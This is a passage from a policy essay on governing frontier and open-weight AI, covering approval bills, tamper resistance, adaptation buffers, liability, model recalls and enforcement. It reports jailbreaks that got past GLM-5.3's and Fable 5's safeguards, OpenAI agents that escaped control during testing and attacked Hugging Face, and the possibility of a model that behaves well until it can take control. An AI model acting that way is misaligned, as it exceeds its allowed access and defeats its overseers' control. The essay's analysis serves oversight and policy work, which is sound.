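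An approval system also needs staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed that one such proposal would bind companies only as far as CAISI, the government's testing centre, could keep up. Suppose five companies each submit six models a year and each review occupies a team for 30 days. The reviews would take 900 days of work, which would occupy about two and a half teams every day of the year. If each company had five times as many models for internal use as for release, reviewing the internal models would take more than twelve teams. A rule on internal deployment could reduce this work by requiring full tests only when a model is substantially more capable than the last one that passed.

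The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is its timetable, since most of its measures would not start until 18 months after the bill passed. A company could finish a closed model 11 to 14 months after passage without ever having to submit it for these tests. If downloadable models continued to trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber abilities, anyone could download an equivalent by the time the measures started.

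The delay would be worse if the bill replaced state laws in the meantime, as earlier federal proposals might have done. DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft it examined could override the three state laws on frontier developers, and FRONTIER's July version targeted the same three. None of the December bills would override stronger state laws. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

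The SAFE AI Act would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers almost immediately. These could help the government decide and act faster, but for the first 18 months it might not have evaluators inside companies to warn it of an emergency. Without them, it would have to rely on voluntary reviews, state reporting rules and whatever the companies chose to tell it. Congress could fix much of this by starting inspections before the detailed safety standards are ready.

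## What is lost when weights are published, and what still works

The controls on an unreleased model depend on its developer's ability to refuse access, whether to its own staff, a customer or a government. Publishing the weights permanently removes that ability, as AISI points out. But patching software, screening DNA orders and restoring a hacked hospital's records don't need the developer's cooperation, and they matter more once criminals can get a capable model.

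### What ends with the upload

| Control | While the developer hosts the model | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off for everyone | The developer can delete only its own copies |
| Monitoring | The developer can record requests and look for misuse | Nobody sees what happens on a private machine |
| Account bans | The developer can shut a user out | The same user can download the file |
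| Safety updates | Every user gets the new version | Anyone can keep the old one |
| Licence terms | The developer can cut off a customer who breaks them | The developer has to find the offender and go to court |

Hosting companies keep some of these controls, because few people can run the largest models at home. But a criminal can look for a host that keeps no records, or rent chips and run the model privately. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that this privacy makes open models a bigger threat than the best closed ones, because a gang could direct teams of hacking agents through a whole intrusion with no AI company watching.

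Licences do little to stop such people. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's Llama models although the licence prohibited it. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, so the company has hardly any terms to enforce.

The same loss of control is why many users want open weights. They can keep their data on their own machines, and no company can change or discontinue the model they depend on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves without a signal, using a model small enough to fit on a phone. The dispute about publication mostly concerns a few models near the frontier, and a rule limited to those would not affect these farmers.

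### Refusals and missing skills

A model refuses dangerous requests because post-training taught it to, and further training can undo this with far less data and computation than it took to build the model. Özcan and colleagues point out that users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they adapt it to their own work.

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, according to the journalists Baptista and Chen. Only the training is part of the weights, so people who run the model themselves can leave out the other protections. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's protected models. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but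 other tests of Z.ai's models also found weak safeguards. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Leicht notes in *Locked Down* that the US government accepted the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 because of its classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Classifiers can't protect a model whose weights are published, because its users control the whole system. A developer who wants to publish weights safely therefore needs a model that lacks the dangerous skill and is hard to retrain. Researchers call the second property tamper resistance and measure it by how much further training the model withstands before the skill returns.

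Early claims of tamper resistance did not hold up well. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined two promising methods and found that small changes to the test could make the protection fail. O'Brien and colleagues achieved the most durable result of 2025 by filtering biology data, which might stop an amateur but not a state laboratory.

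Their models, like those in Rathi and Radford's 2026 study, were far below frontier size. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro offers a different kind of evidence at full scale. Moonshot said it had reduced the model's hacking ability, yet *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked it first among open-weight models for general ability, so weakening one skill evidently didn't ruin the others. However, a low hacking score at release doesn't measure how much work it would take to restore the skill, which is what a regulator needs to know. Leicht advises supporters of open models to fund this research, since it could give governments a reason to permit releases they would otherwise block.

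### Three releases

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs. It withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published a version with 124 million weights immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model of 1.5 billion weights in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published a replica, which they said cost about $50,000 in computing. Withholding the full model had delayed public access to an equivalent by about six months. The delay probably prevented little harm, because GPT-2 was fairly harmless. But at each stage OpenAI could still have withheld the larger versions.

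In February 2023, Meta tried to limit access to LLaMA by giving the weights only to researchers who applied and were approved. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Vetting failed because every approved researcher had a complete copy of the model rather than a login to it. Meta asked websites to remove copies, which made the model slightly harder to find. Within weeks, a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop, and researchers at Stanford had fine-tuned it into a chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600. Meta published the next version, Llama 2, openly that July.

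The outcome was worse with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI published in August 2022. People soon used it to make sexual images of real people and of children. That November, Stability AI released a second version after filtering most sexual images out of the training data, but many users stayed with the first. In autumn 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted to a single dark-web forum in one month, and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal. In August 2024 Runway, which had published the popular version 1.5, removed it from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but other people's copies remained available. If Stable Diffusion had been a hosted service, its makers could have moved every user to the filtered version as soon as it was ready.

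### What one more release adds

Supporters of open models often object that criminals already have search engines, older models and ordinary hacking tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people can already do, after allowing for existing defences. The paper finds too little evidence to judge this risk for most kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Fake intimate images were an exception, because open models had clearly made them easier to produce.

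OpenAI applied a similar test before it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, in August 2025. It trained the larger model to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. The resulting model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, and at most slightly better at biology than other open models. OpenAI took this as support for publishing.

The comparison depends on the baseline, and each release raises it. If ten models in a row each increase what attackers can do by 10%, every developer can truthfully say that its own contribution was small, but together they multiply it by:

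1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

A regulator can avoid this by fixing the baseline at a certain date or by capping the capability of open models.

For hacking, the 2026 evidence of added capability is much stronger than what Kapoor and colleagues had in 2024. In a July 2026 test by the British and American governments, the leading US models achieved full exploits on 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 achieved none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A month later, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The results come from different tests and aren't directly comparable, but the change looks more than marginal.

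Evidence of added harm is weaker. Blanco quotes Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, as saying on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models, and it does count against predictions of immediate disaster. But a month is a short time, and many attacks could go unattributed because a victim usually can't tell which model an intruder ran on a private machine.

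### Who gains more

Z.ai argued that a few closed companies shouldn't control advanced tools, and that small security teams and volunteers who maintain free software should have them too. The argument has some force. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using the models most capable of exploits. A lone volunteer may find that difficult. Hugging Face also used open-weight models while fighting off OpenAI's agents in July.

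Still, attackers gain more from publication than most defenders do. A hospital that wants AI to check its software can usually buy access to a better closed model, and doesn't mind if the provider keeps a record. For criminals, that record is the main obstacle to using AI at all, and a private copy removes it. Most defenders gain only a cheaper or more convenient tool. Publication helps defenders more if they can't send their data to an outside company or if the closed companies turn them away. Developers could help many of these defenders by widening access to hosted models, and could later withdraw that access.

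The balance also varies by type of harm. A software company that finds a flaw with AI can fix it for every customer. Someone who appears in a fake sexual image gets no comparable benefit from having the image generator. In biology, a model might help design a vaccine as well as a pathogen, but the vaccine still needs trials and manufacturing. The argument that openness helps defence is therefore much more convincing for software than for fake sexual images or biology.

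### When somebody else will publish anyway

If a company withholds a model and another company publishes an equivalent two months later, withholding it has delayed the capability by two months. How much that delay helps depends on how close other developers are. When Amazon published its model Ergo on 1 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available and scored higher overall. Keeping Ergo private would have protected the public very little, unless Ergo was better at something dangerous that the overall score doesn't reflect.

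Withholding the best open model is more useful, because no substitute exists yet. It also requires only a few companies to cooperate, but they are mostly Chinese and have no common standard. Özcan and colleagues observe that one developer can publish a model with minimal evaluation even if another developer considers it too dangerous to release. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in summer 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have bound American developers and perhaps American hosts, but it would not have stopped people elsewhere from downloading Kimi or GLM.

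The time a refusal can gain depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Raschka measures this lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal score to the day the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because no better open model had appeared. The usual figure of "three months" is the second number, but defenders had only 64 days to prepare before the weights were released. At release, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

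The gap seems larger in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months, which is based on GLM-5.3, but other measures give different results. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had beaten both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws, which would mean no lag on that skill. An open model with exploit-building skills similar to Mythos Preview's appeared about five months after it. Public benchmarks also tend to make open models look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Defenders should probably plan around the lower figures, since being ready early does less harm than being late.

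Distillation shortens the lag by letting a developer train on answers from another company's model. Stanford researchers trained Alpaca on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model instead of paying people to write them. A Chinese company can begin collecting answers on the day a closed model goes on sale. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House said that models made this way only appear comparable on some tests. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking skills of GLM-5.1.

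Distillation may also help explain why open models lag further behind in hacking than in general ability. Closed models refuse many hacking requests, so open models trained on their outputs have fewer good answers to copy. If so, a developer that limits dangerous skills to trusted users delays misuse both by keeping criminals from using those skills in its own model and by slowing their spread to open models.

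Open models can also make up some of the difference by using more computation. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. The extra computation can be cheap. AISI paid about $85 for one long simulated attack with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and estimated that the same amount of text from DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost $1.19. The DeepSeek model didn't get as far in the simulation, but an attacker could run it around 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 attempt.

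### Defences that don't need the developer

Software updates protect against attackers whatever model they use. Their weakness is the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that during this gap, GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits could let an attacker read a user's files and steal saved passwords just by getting the user to visit a malicious page. Through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, defenders found more than 10,000 flaws before comparable open models arrived, but the full benefit depends on software makers closing the patch gap.

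Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening is of little use while almost nobody knows what to order, but it becomes more useful as AI spreads that knowledge, because the customer still needs the physical material. Screeners do have to keep up with AI design tools. In 2025 Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that publicly available AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. Before publishing, they worked with screening companies on an update, and the improved software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

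Organisations can also prepare to recover from attacks that succeed. A hospital that keeps an offline copy of its records and has staff practise restoring them may lose a day to an attack instead of a month. These preparations don't depend on predicting which model an attacker will use.

Rules for hosting services also keep some value, though it shrinks over time. A government can require hosts to check customers, watch for attacks and report them, and this covers most users as long as the best open models need a rack of expensive chips. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. After that, people can run the same level of capability at home, and the rules apply only to those who still choose to rent.

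The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that limiting who has AI is brittle because it depends on one chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. That is a good reason to build resilience while keeping the limits. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats adaptation as a complement to restrictions on models. Restrictions give people time to put defences in place.

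### Nine months of work in six

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability appearing in frontier models and reaching widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", during which people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. The frontier gets more expensive to reach, so governments may be able to monitor the few companies there. A fixed capability gets cheaper every year, so keeping it from everyone would take increasingly intrusive controls.

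The adaptation period can be longer if developers delay open releases or if researchers clearly forecast a capability before any model has it. Toner supports limited delays for this purpose, but not an attempt to stop the spread indefinitely.

Suppose a hacking capability appears in a closed model, reaches open models six months later, and the defence against it takes nine months to install across all hospitals. If defenders begin at once, they finish three months late. But they don't leave every hospital exposed for three months, because they protect some earlier than others. If installation proceeds at a steady rate, takes D months, and starts B months before attackers get the capability, the average time a hospital spends exposed is:

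(D − B)² ÷ 2D months, when B is less than D

| When installation starts | Hospitals protected when open models catch up | Average time exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months before the closed model appears | 100% | None |
| When the closed model appears | 67% | 15 days |
| 2 months later | 44% | 42 days |
| When open models catch up | 0% | 137 days |

Starting late adds considerably to exposure, but even a short delay in publication can reduce it. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model. In the second row, two extra weeks would cut the average exposure from 15 days to about 11.

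The average doesn't show who is protected last. A hospital with old equipment and no security staff is likely to be in the final third, and attackers can look for such places. Defenders can reduce the harm by protecting the most important systems first, even if the whole process then takes longer. AI also keeps improving during the nine months, which is a harder problem. If another dangerous capability appears every four months, defenders will have two or three installations running at once. Toner concedes that adaptation may fail if progress is very fast, and she doesn't expect it to deal with AI systems that escape human control.

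Events in 2026 followed the example fairly closely at first. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and GLM-5.3's weights came out about five months later, in late August. A nine-month installation that began in April would have been a little over half finished by then. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

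The timing alone doesn't show that GLM-5.3 caused the rise. The agency described attackers who combined automated tools with cheap open models, but also some who bought illicitly resold access to AI models. A company that hosts a closed model can shut down those accounts. Researchers had also found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August, before GLM-5.3 was available to download.

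The agency's description of the attacks also doesn't fit the example well. It said the methods weren't new, only faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen. So the victims mostly lacked defences that had existed for years, and a longer adaptation period would have helped them only if they had used it to put those defences in place. Delaying the next open release by a few months will do little for an organisation that still hasn't installed last year's updates, but paying someone to install them would still help.

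## Enforcement after the fact

When defences fail and AI harms someone, a court or regulator can still make the company responsible pay, take its product off the market or order changes. Lawyers call this post hoc enforcement. Its advantage over licences and tests is that nobody has to predict the harm, but it depends on things that may be missing by the time the harm occurs.

| What enforcement can do | What it needs |
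|---|---|
| Compensate victims | A defendant they can identify, proof that it caused the harm, and enough assets to pay |
| Deter other companies | The same, and companies that expect to pay when they decide how careful to be |
| Withdraw a product | A product that someone can still reach |
| Correct a product or practice | A company that still controls it, and a way to check the work |
| Teach | Records of what happened that other people can read |

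Suppose a criminal uses an open-weight model on a private machine to break into a hospital. The hospital may never find out who did it or which model they used. If it does find out, the model's developer will argue that the criminal caused the harm and that another model would have worked just as well. The criminal probably can't pay, and nobody can withdraw the model. But investigators can publish how the intruder got in, which would help other hospitals.

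### When a company can't pay for the harm

The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation in "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (1984). He argued that liability has advantages because companies usually know more than regulators about their own risks, and because lawsuits cost society little until somebody is hurt, whereas a regulator has to supervise everyone all the time. But a company may not have enough money to pay for the harm, or may escape a lawsuit, for example because the harm took years to appear or victims couldn't trace its source. Shavell considered these reasons to prefer regulation, and concluded that society usually needs both.

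The first reason to prefer regulation matters a great deal for AI. Suppose a firm with $10 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and could halve that chance by spending $1 billion on a precaution.

| | Society | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the harm happens | $1 trillion | $10 billion |
| Expected loss without the precaution | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Expected loss with the precaution | $5 billion | $50 million |
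| Saving | $5 billion | $50 million |

The precaution saves society five times what it costs, but it costs the firm twenty times what the firm would save, so the firm declines it. Raising the damages wouldn't help, because a court can't collect more than the firm has. Liability alone would persuade the firm to buy the precaution only if its assets exceeded:

$1 billion ÷ 0.005 = $200 billion

Alphabet, which owns Google, is worth far more than that. But most of a technology company's market value comes from the profits investors expect it to make, and they would expect much less after a trillion-dollar disaster. Much of the money might therefore be gone before victims reached court. A start-up that fine-tunes somebody else's open-weight model has very little to lose.

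The legal scholar Gabriel Weil replies in "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024) that courts should charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens. If an AI system caused a smaller harm that could have been much worse, the developer would pay punitive damages on top of compensation, for the larger risk it had taken. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, and Weil would remove that requirement.

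To see when this would work, suppose the firm also has a probability s of causing a smaller, related accident, for which a court would make it pay a total of D billion dollars. If the precaution halves this probability too, the firm will buy it when:

0.5 × s × D + 0.05 > 1

D has to be more than $3.8 billion if s is 50%, and more than $19 billion if s is 10%. The firm has only $10 billion, so punitive damages can change its decision only if s is above 19%. Weil's method therefore works only if small accidents are fairly common. It does nothing about a danger that comes without warning, such as a model that behaves well until it is capable of taking control.

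The US Constitution also limits punitive damages, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the smaller accident did $100 million of damage, a total payment of $3.8 billion would include $3.7 billion in punitive damages, or 37 times the compensation.

Weil would also require developers to buy insurance. With $200 billion of cover, a fair premium for the firm would be about $2 billion, or $1 billion if it took the precaution, and the saving would pay for the precaution. The insurer would also have a reason to send inspectors. But insurers probably wouldn't sell that much cover. American nuclear plants each carry about $500 million of private insurance, and an industry-wide fund raises the total to around $16 billion. The insurer would also need to know that the risk was 1% and that the precaution halved it. If it couldn't tell careful developers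 from careless ones, it would charge them all the same premium, so taking the precaution wouldn't save the firm any money on insurance.

Liability is much better suited to ordinary harms, such as an AI agent that deletes a customer's files. The customer knows whom to sue, the company can afford to pay, and it probably understands the fault better than any regulator. A legislature could reasonably leave these cases to the courts and still require precautions against harms that no company could pay for.

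### Recalling bottles and deleting models

In autumn 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of an early antibacterial drug. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and American law didn't require the company to test the product's safety. More than 100 people died, about a third of them children.

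The US Food and Drug Administration sent almost all of its 239 inspectors to find the rest. They followed shipping records to pharmacies, and from there to doctors and patients. They recovered just over 234 of the 240 gallons the company had made. The few gallons they missed had caused the deaths, so the recall probably saved many lives.

The agency was lucky to have the power to do this. The word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it didn't, so the agency could seize it for its false label. If Massengill had called it a solution, the inspectors would have had no legal basis for taking it. The company's fine was only about $26,000, which would hardly deter anyone. But the deaths led Congress to pass a 1938 law requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

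Since 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has ordered several companies to delete AI models. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had trained a face-recognition model on its users' pictures without proper consent. Deleting the pictures would have left the company with the model, so the FTC also ordered it to delete "any models or algorithms" developed from them. A 2024 order required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete models and banned it from using facial recognition in its stores for five years.

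It is usually hard to prove that every copy is gone, and the law professor Oren Perez points out in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that further training can also make a copy hard to recognise. Both orders rely on the company's statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it has deleted everything. That is reasonable protection against a company with a reputation to lose. But a deletion order covers only the copies that the defendant holds, not weights that other people have already downloaded.

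Inspectors in 1937, by contrast, knew how many gallons they were looking for, and a bottle they had seized couldn't poison anyone. The Rite Aid order's ban on use is easier to enforce than its deletion requirement, since customers can see a camera and employees can report one. Somebody using a hacking model at home would be much harder to notice.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A government can withdraw a hosted model faster than inspectors can collect bottles. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, with some of its safeguards lifted, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. Claude Fable 5 went to the public on 9 June, with classifiers that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

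At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required it to suspend access to Fable 5 and a second model for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to do so, according to an Axios headline cited by Perez.

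The directive did not explain the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. In this one, the user asked Fable 5 to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws in it. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop the release of new frontier models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but the government never published the directive, so outsiders can't tell whether officials knew of something worse.

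Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated jailbreak, and the government let access resume in stages. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal.

Anthropic was able to cut off hundreds of millions of people in an evening because it had kept the model's weights private. If it had published them on 9 June, it could not have cut off anyone who had already downloaded them.

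| Aim of the order | Fable 5 as a hosted service | The same model with published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stop public use | Anthropic switches it off | Hosts that obey American law stop offering it, and other copies keep running |
| Keep it from foreigners | Anthropic withdraws it from everyone | Too late for anyone who has downloaded it |
| Repair the safeguards | Anthropic adds a classifier for every user | Users can decline to install it |

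The order came about three days after the release, by which time many people would have had copies. The government might also have needed a different law, because American export rules generally don't cover technology that its owner has already published.

The case shows that a government can withdraw a hosted model quickly, but not that this government was right to do so. The ease of withdrawing a model also makes the power easy to misuse. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls and says AI developers should consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality. With such checks, Anthropic could have kept the models available to Americans, but it would have had to collect personal information from every user.

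Aviation regulators have acted both quickly and openly. In March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the second of two fatal crashes, before investigators had established the cause. It published the order, and in November 2020 it published the repairs each aircraft needed before it could fly again. Anthropic said it wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A law creating such a process could let officials act the same evening and require them to explain their decision within days.

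### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Fable 5 was unusual because most AI systems that cause harm keep running. Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, as it stood in May 2026. He set aside 80 incidents to develop his method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. He fixed the questions and the rules for settling disagreements in advance, and decided the hardest cases himself. After he removed incidents in which AI was only incidental, 1,213 remained.

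Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 cases, or about 80%. In the other 241, the most common cause was that a company chose to withdraw or suspend the system, which happened in 76 cases. Agencies and governments stopped the system in 58 cases, courts in 41, platforms or cloud providers in 34, and a technical cutoff inside the system in 32.

Perez found that in 340 of the 972 cases, somebody had the means and the authority to stop what happened but didn't use them. The other 632 could have been stopped in principle, but there was an obstacle. He classified it as legal if the technology existed but nobody had clear authority to use it or compel its use, and as technical if someone would have had to invent or build the means.

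| Type of harm | Cases | Legal element missing | Technical element missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 139 | 92% | 8% |
| Societal | 143 | 90% | 10% |
| Informational | 286 | 83% | 17% |
| Physical | 64 | 20% | 80% |

For AI agents, which act over many steps with little supervision, the missing element was technical in 30 of 35 cases. A legislature can give a regulator authority over a fraud-detection system that is already in use, because the means to switch it off exist. But if a robot has no reliable way to detect danger and stop, a court order won't supply one in time, so its maker has to build one before the robot is put to use.

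The 80% figure doesn't measure how often enforcement fails. Perez counts only interruptions, so a system that kept running while its maker paid compensation or repaired it later counts as unstopped. Incidents stopped before they did harm are also less likely to reach the database. And it is hard to decide what counts as a stop. Perez counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a fatal crash, but not a shopping centre's withdrawal of its security robots within days of one hitting a child.

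The division between legal and technical gaps is less certain still. The two models agreed on whether a stop had been possible in only about 60% of cases before Perez resolved their differences. He also classified harm from deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap by rule, although he accepts that platforms can't reliably screen out such content in advance. Someone who gave more weight to that problem would call many of those cases technical. The contrast between physical harm and the rest is large enough that it would probably remain after some reclassification, but the exact percentages might change.

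Perez also surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, concern a system in operation. The other four concern matters such as a service's availability on the market. The EU's AI Act requires a stop button on high-risk systems but gives no public authority the power to use it. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI describe when to delay development or release, but not how to halt a model already running.

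None of the 40 fully explains how several companies should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must keep, or when the system may restart. This matters for agents because one company may run the model, another the program that carries out its instructions, and a third the servers. Switching off the model doesn't reverse payments the program has already made, and the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. Perez notes that the bill doesn't cover the servers, chips or power supply.

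### Suing over a near miss

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July and other incidents. The California Attorney General's Office, in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state argues that this was unfair competition and a public nuisance.

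Hugging Face itself stopped the July intrusion, and the damage was small compared with what more capable agents might do. The suit is therefore an early test of whether courts will penalise a developer for a near miss. The suit resembles Weil's proposal, except that the state isn't asking for damages in proportion to a possible catastrophe.

California wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be:

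80 × $2,500 = $200,000

That is trivial for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. But California courts can count each deceptive statement or each person deceived as a separate violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. If OpenAI had misled a million Californians and the judge imposed the full $2,500 for each of them, it could owe $2.5 billion.

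A penalty that large would certainly get other developers' attention, but it would punish OpenAI more heavily for what it said about safety than for what it did. Competitors might conclude that they can reduce their own risk by promising less. The nuisance claim is more useful here because it concerns the dangerous practices themselves. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from those practices.

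OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed out that it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Other companies having the same problem doesn't excuse carelessness. But if the company that publishes the most about its failures is the one that gets sued, others may publish less.

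The state disputes OpenAI's openness. Smalley quotes the complaint's claim that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded more transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The suit depends on the company's records. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and a list of earlier incidents is the best evidence that it was. Recording near misses makes later ones harder to excuse, which should make a company more careful but also gives it a reason to stop recording them.

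American aviation reduced this problem by separating the study of mistakes from their punishment. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations they report promptly. A similar rule for AI could protect a company that reported an incident within days, but leave it liable for hiding one or for ignoring repeated warnings.

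It will be hard to tell whether the suit deters anyone. OpenAI had already paused training twice and tightened its controls before Bonta sued. It did so perhaps partly because his office was investigating, but also because the attack had alarmed its staff and customers. The suit came about four months after the attack, and a trial could take years. OpenAI could train several more generations of models in that time, and a penalty at the end wouldn't remove them.

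The court-ordered changes could matter more than the money, because they would apply to training runs that haven't started yet. A judge could order some of them before the trial if California showed that waiting would be too dangerous. But such orders are hard to supervise. Perez gives the example of Apple, which obeyed an order to let app makers link to outside payment pages, then charged a commission on the purchases and showed users a warning screen designed to put them off. The judge could see the commission and the screen, and held Apple in contempt. A judge checking whether OpenAI had properly contained its agents would need help from someone with access to the company's systems, such as an embedded evaluator free to report to the court.

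## Committing in advance

A court usually orders a company to change its practices only after something has gone wrong. A company could instead promise, before it trains a model, what it will do if the model fails a safety test. This pre-commitment needs no new law, and it binds the company to an action that it may later want to avoid.

### Why a sincere promise can fail

Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and releasing the model would earn $3 billion. If the model is dangerous, release would also cost the developer $2.5 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. A developer that knew this in advance wouldn't train the model, because it would lose half a billion dollars:

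3 − 1 − 2.5 = −0.5

Once it has trained the model, the $1 billion is gone whether it releases the model or not. Holding the model back earns nothing, while release now brings:

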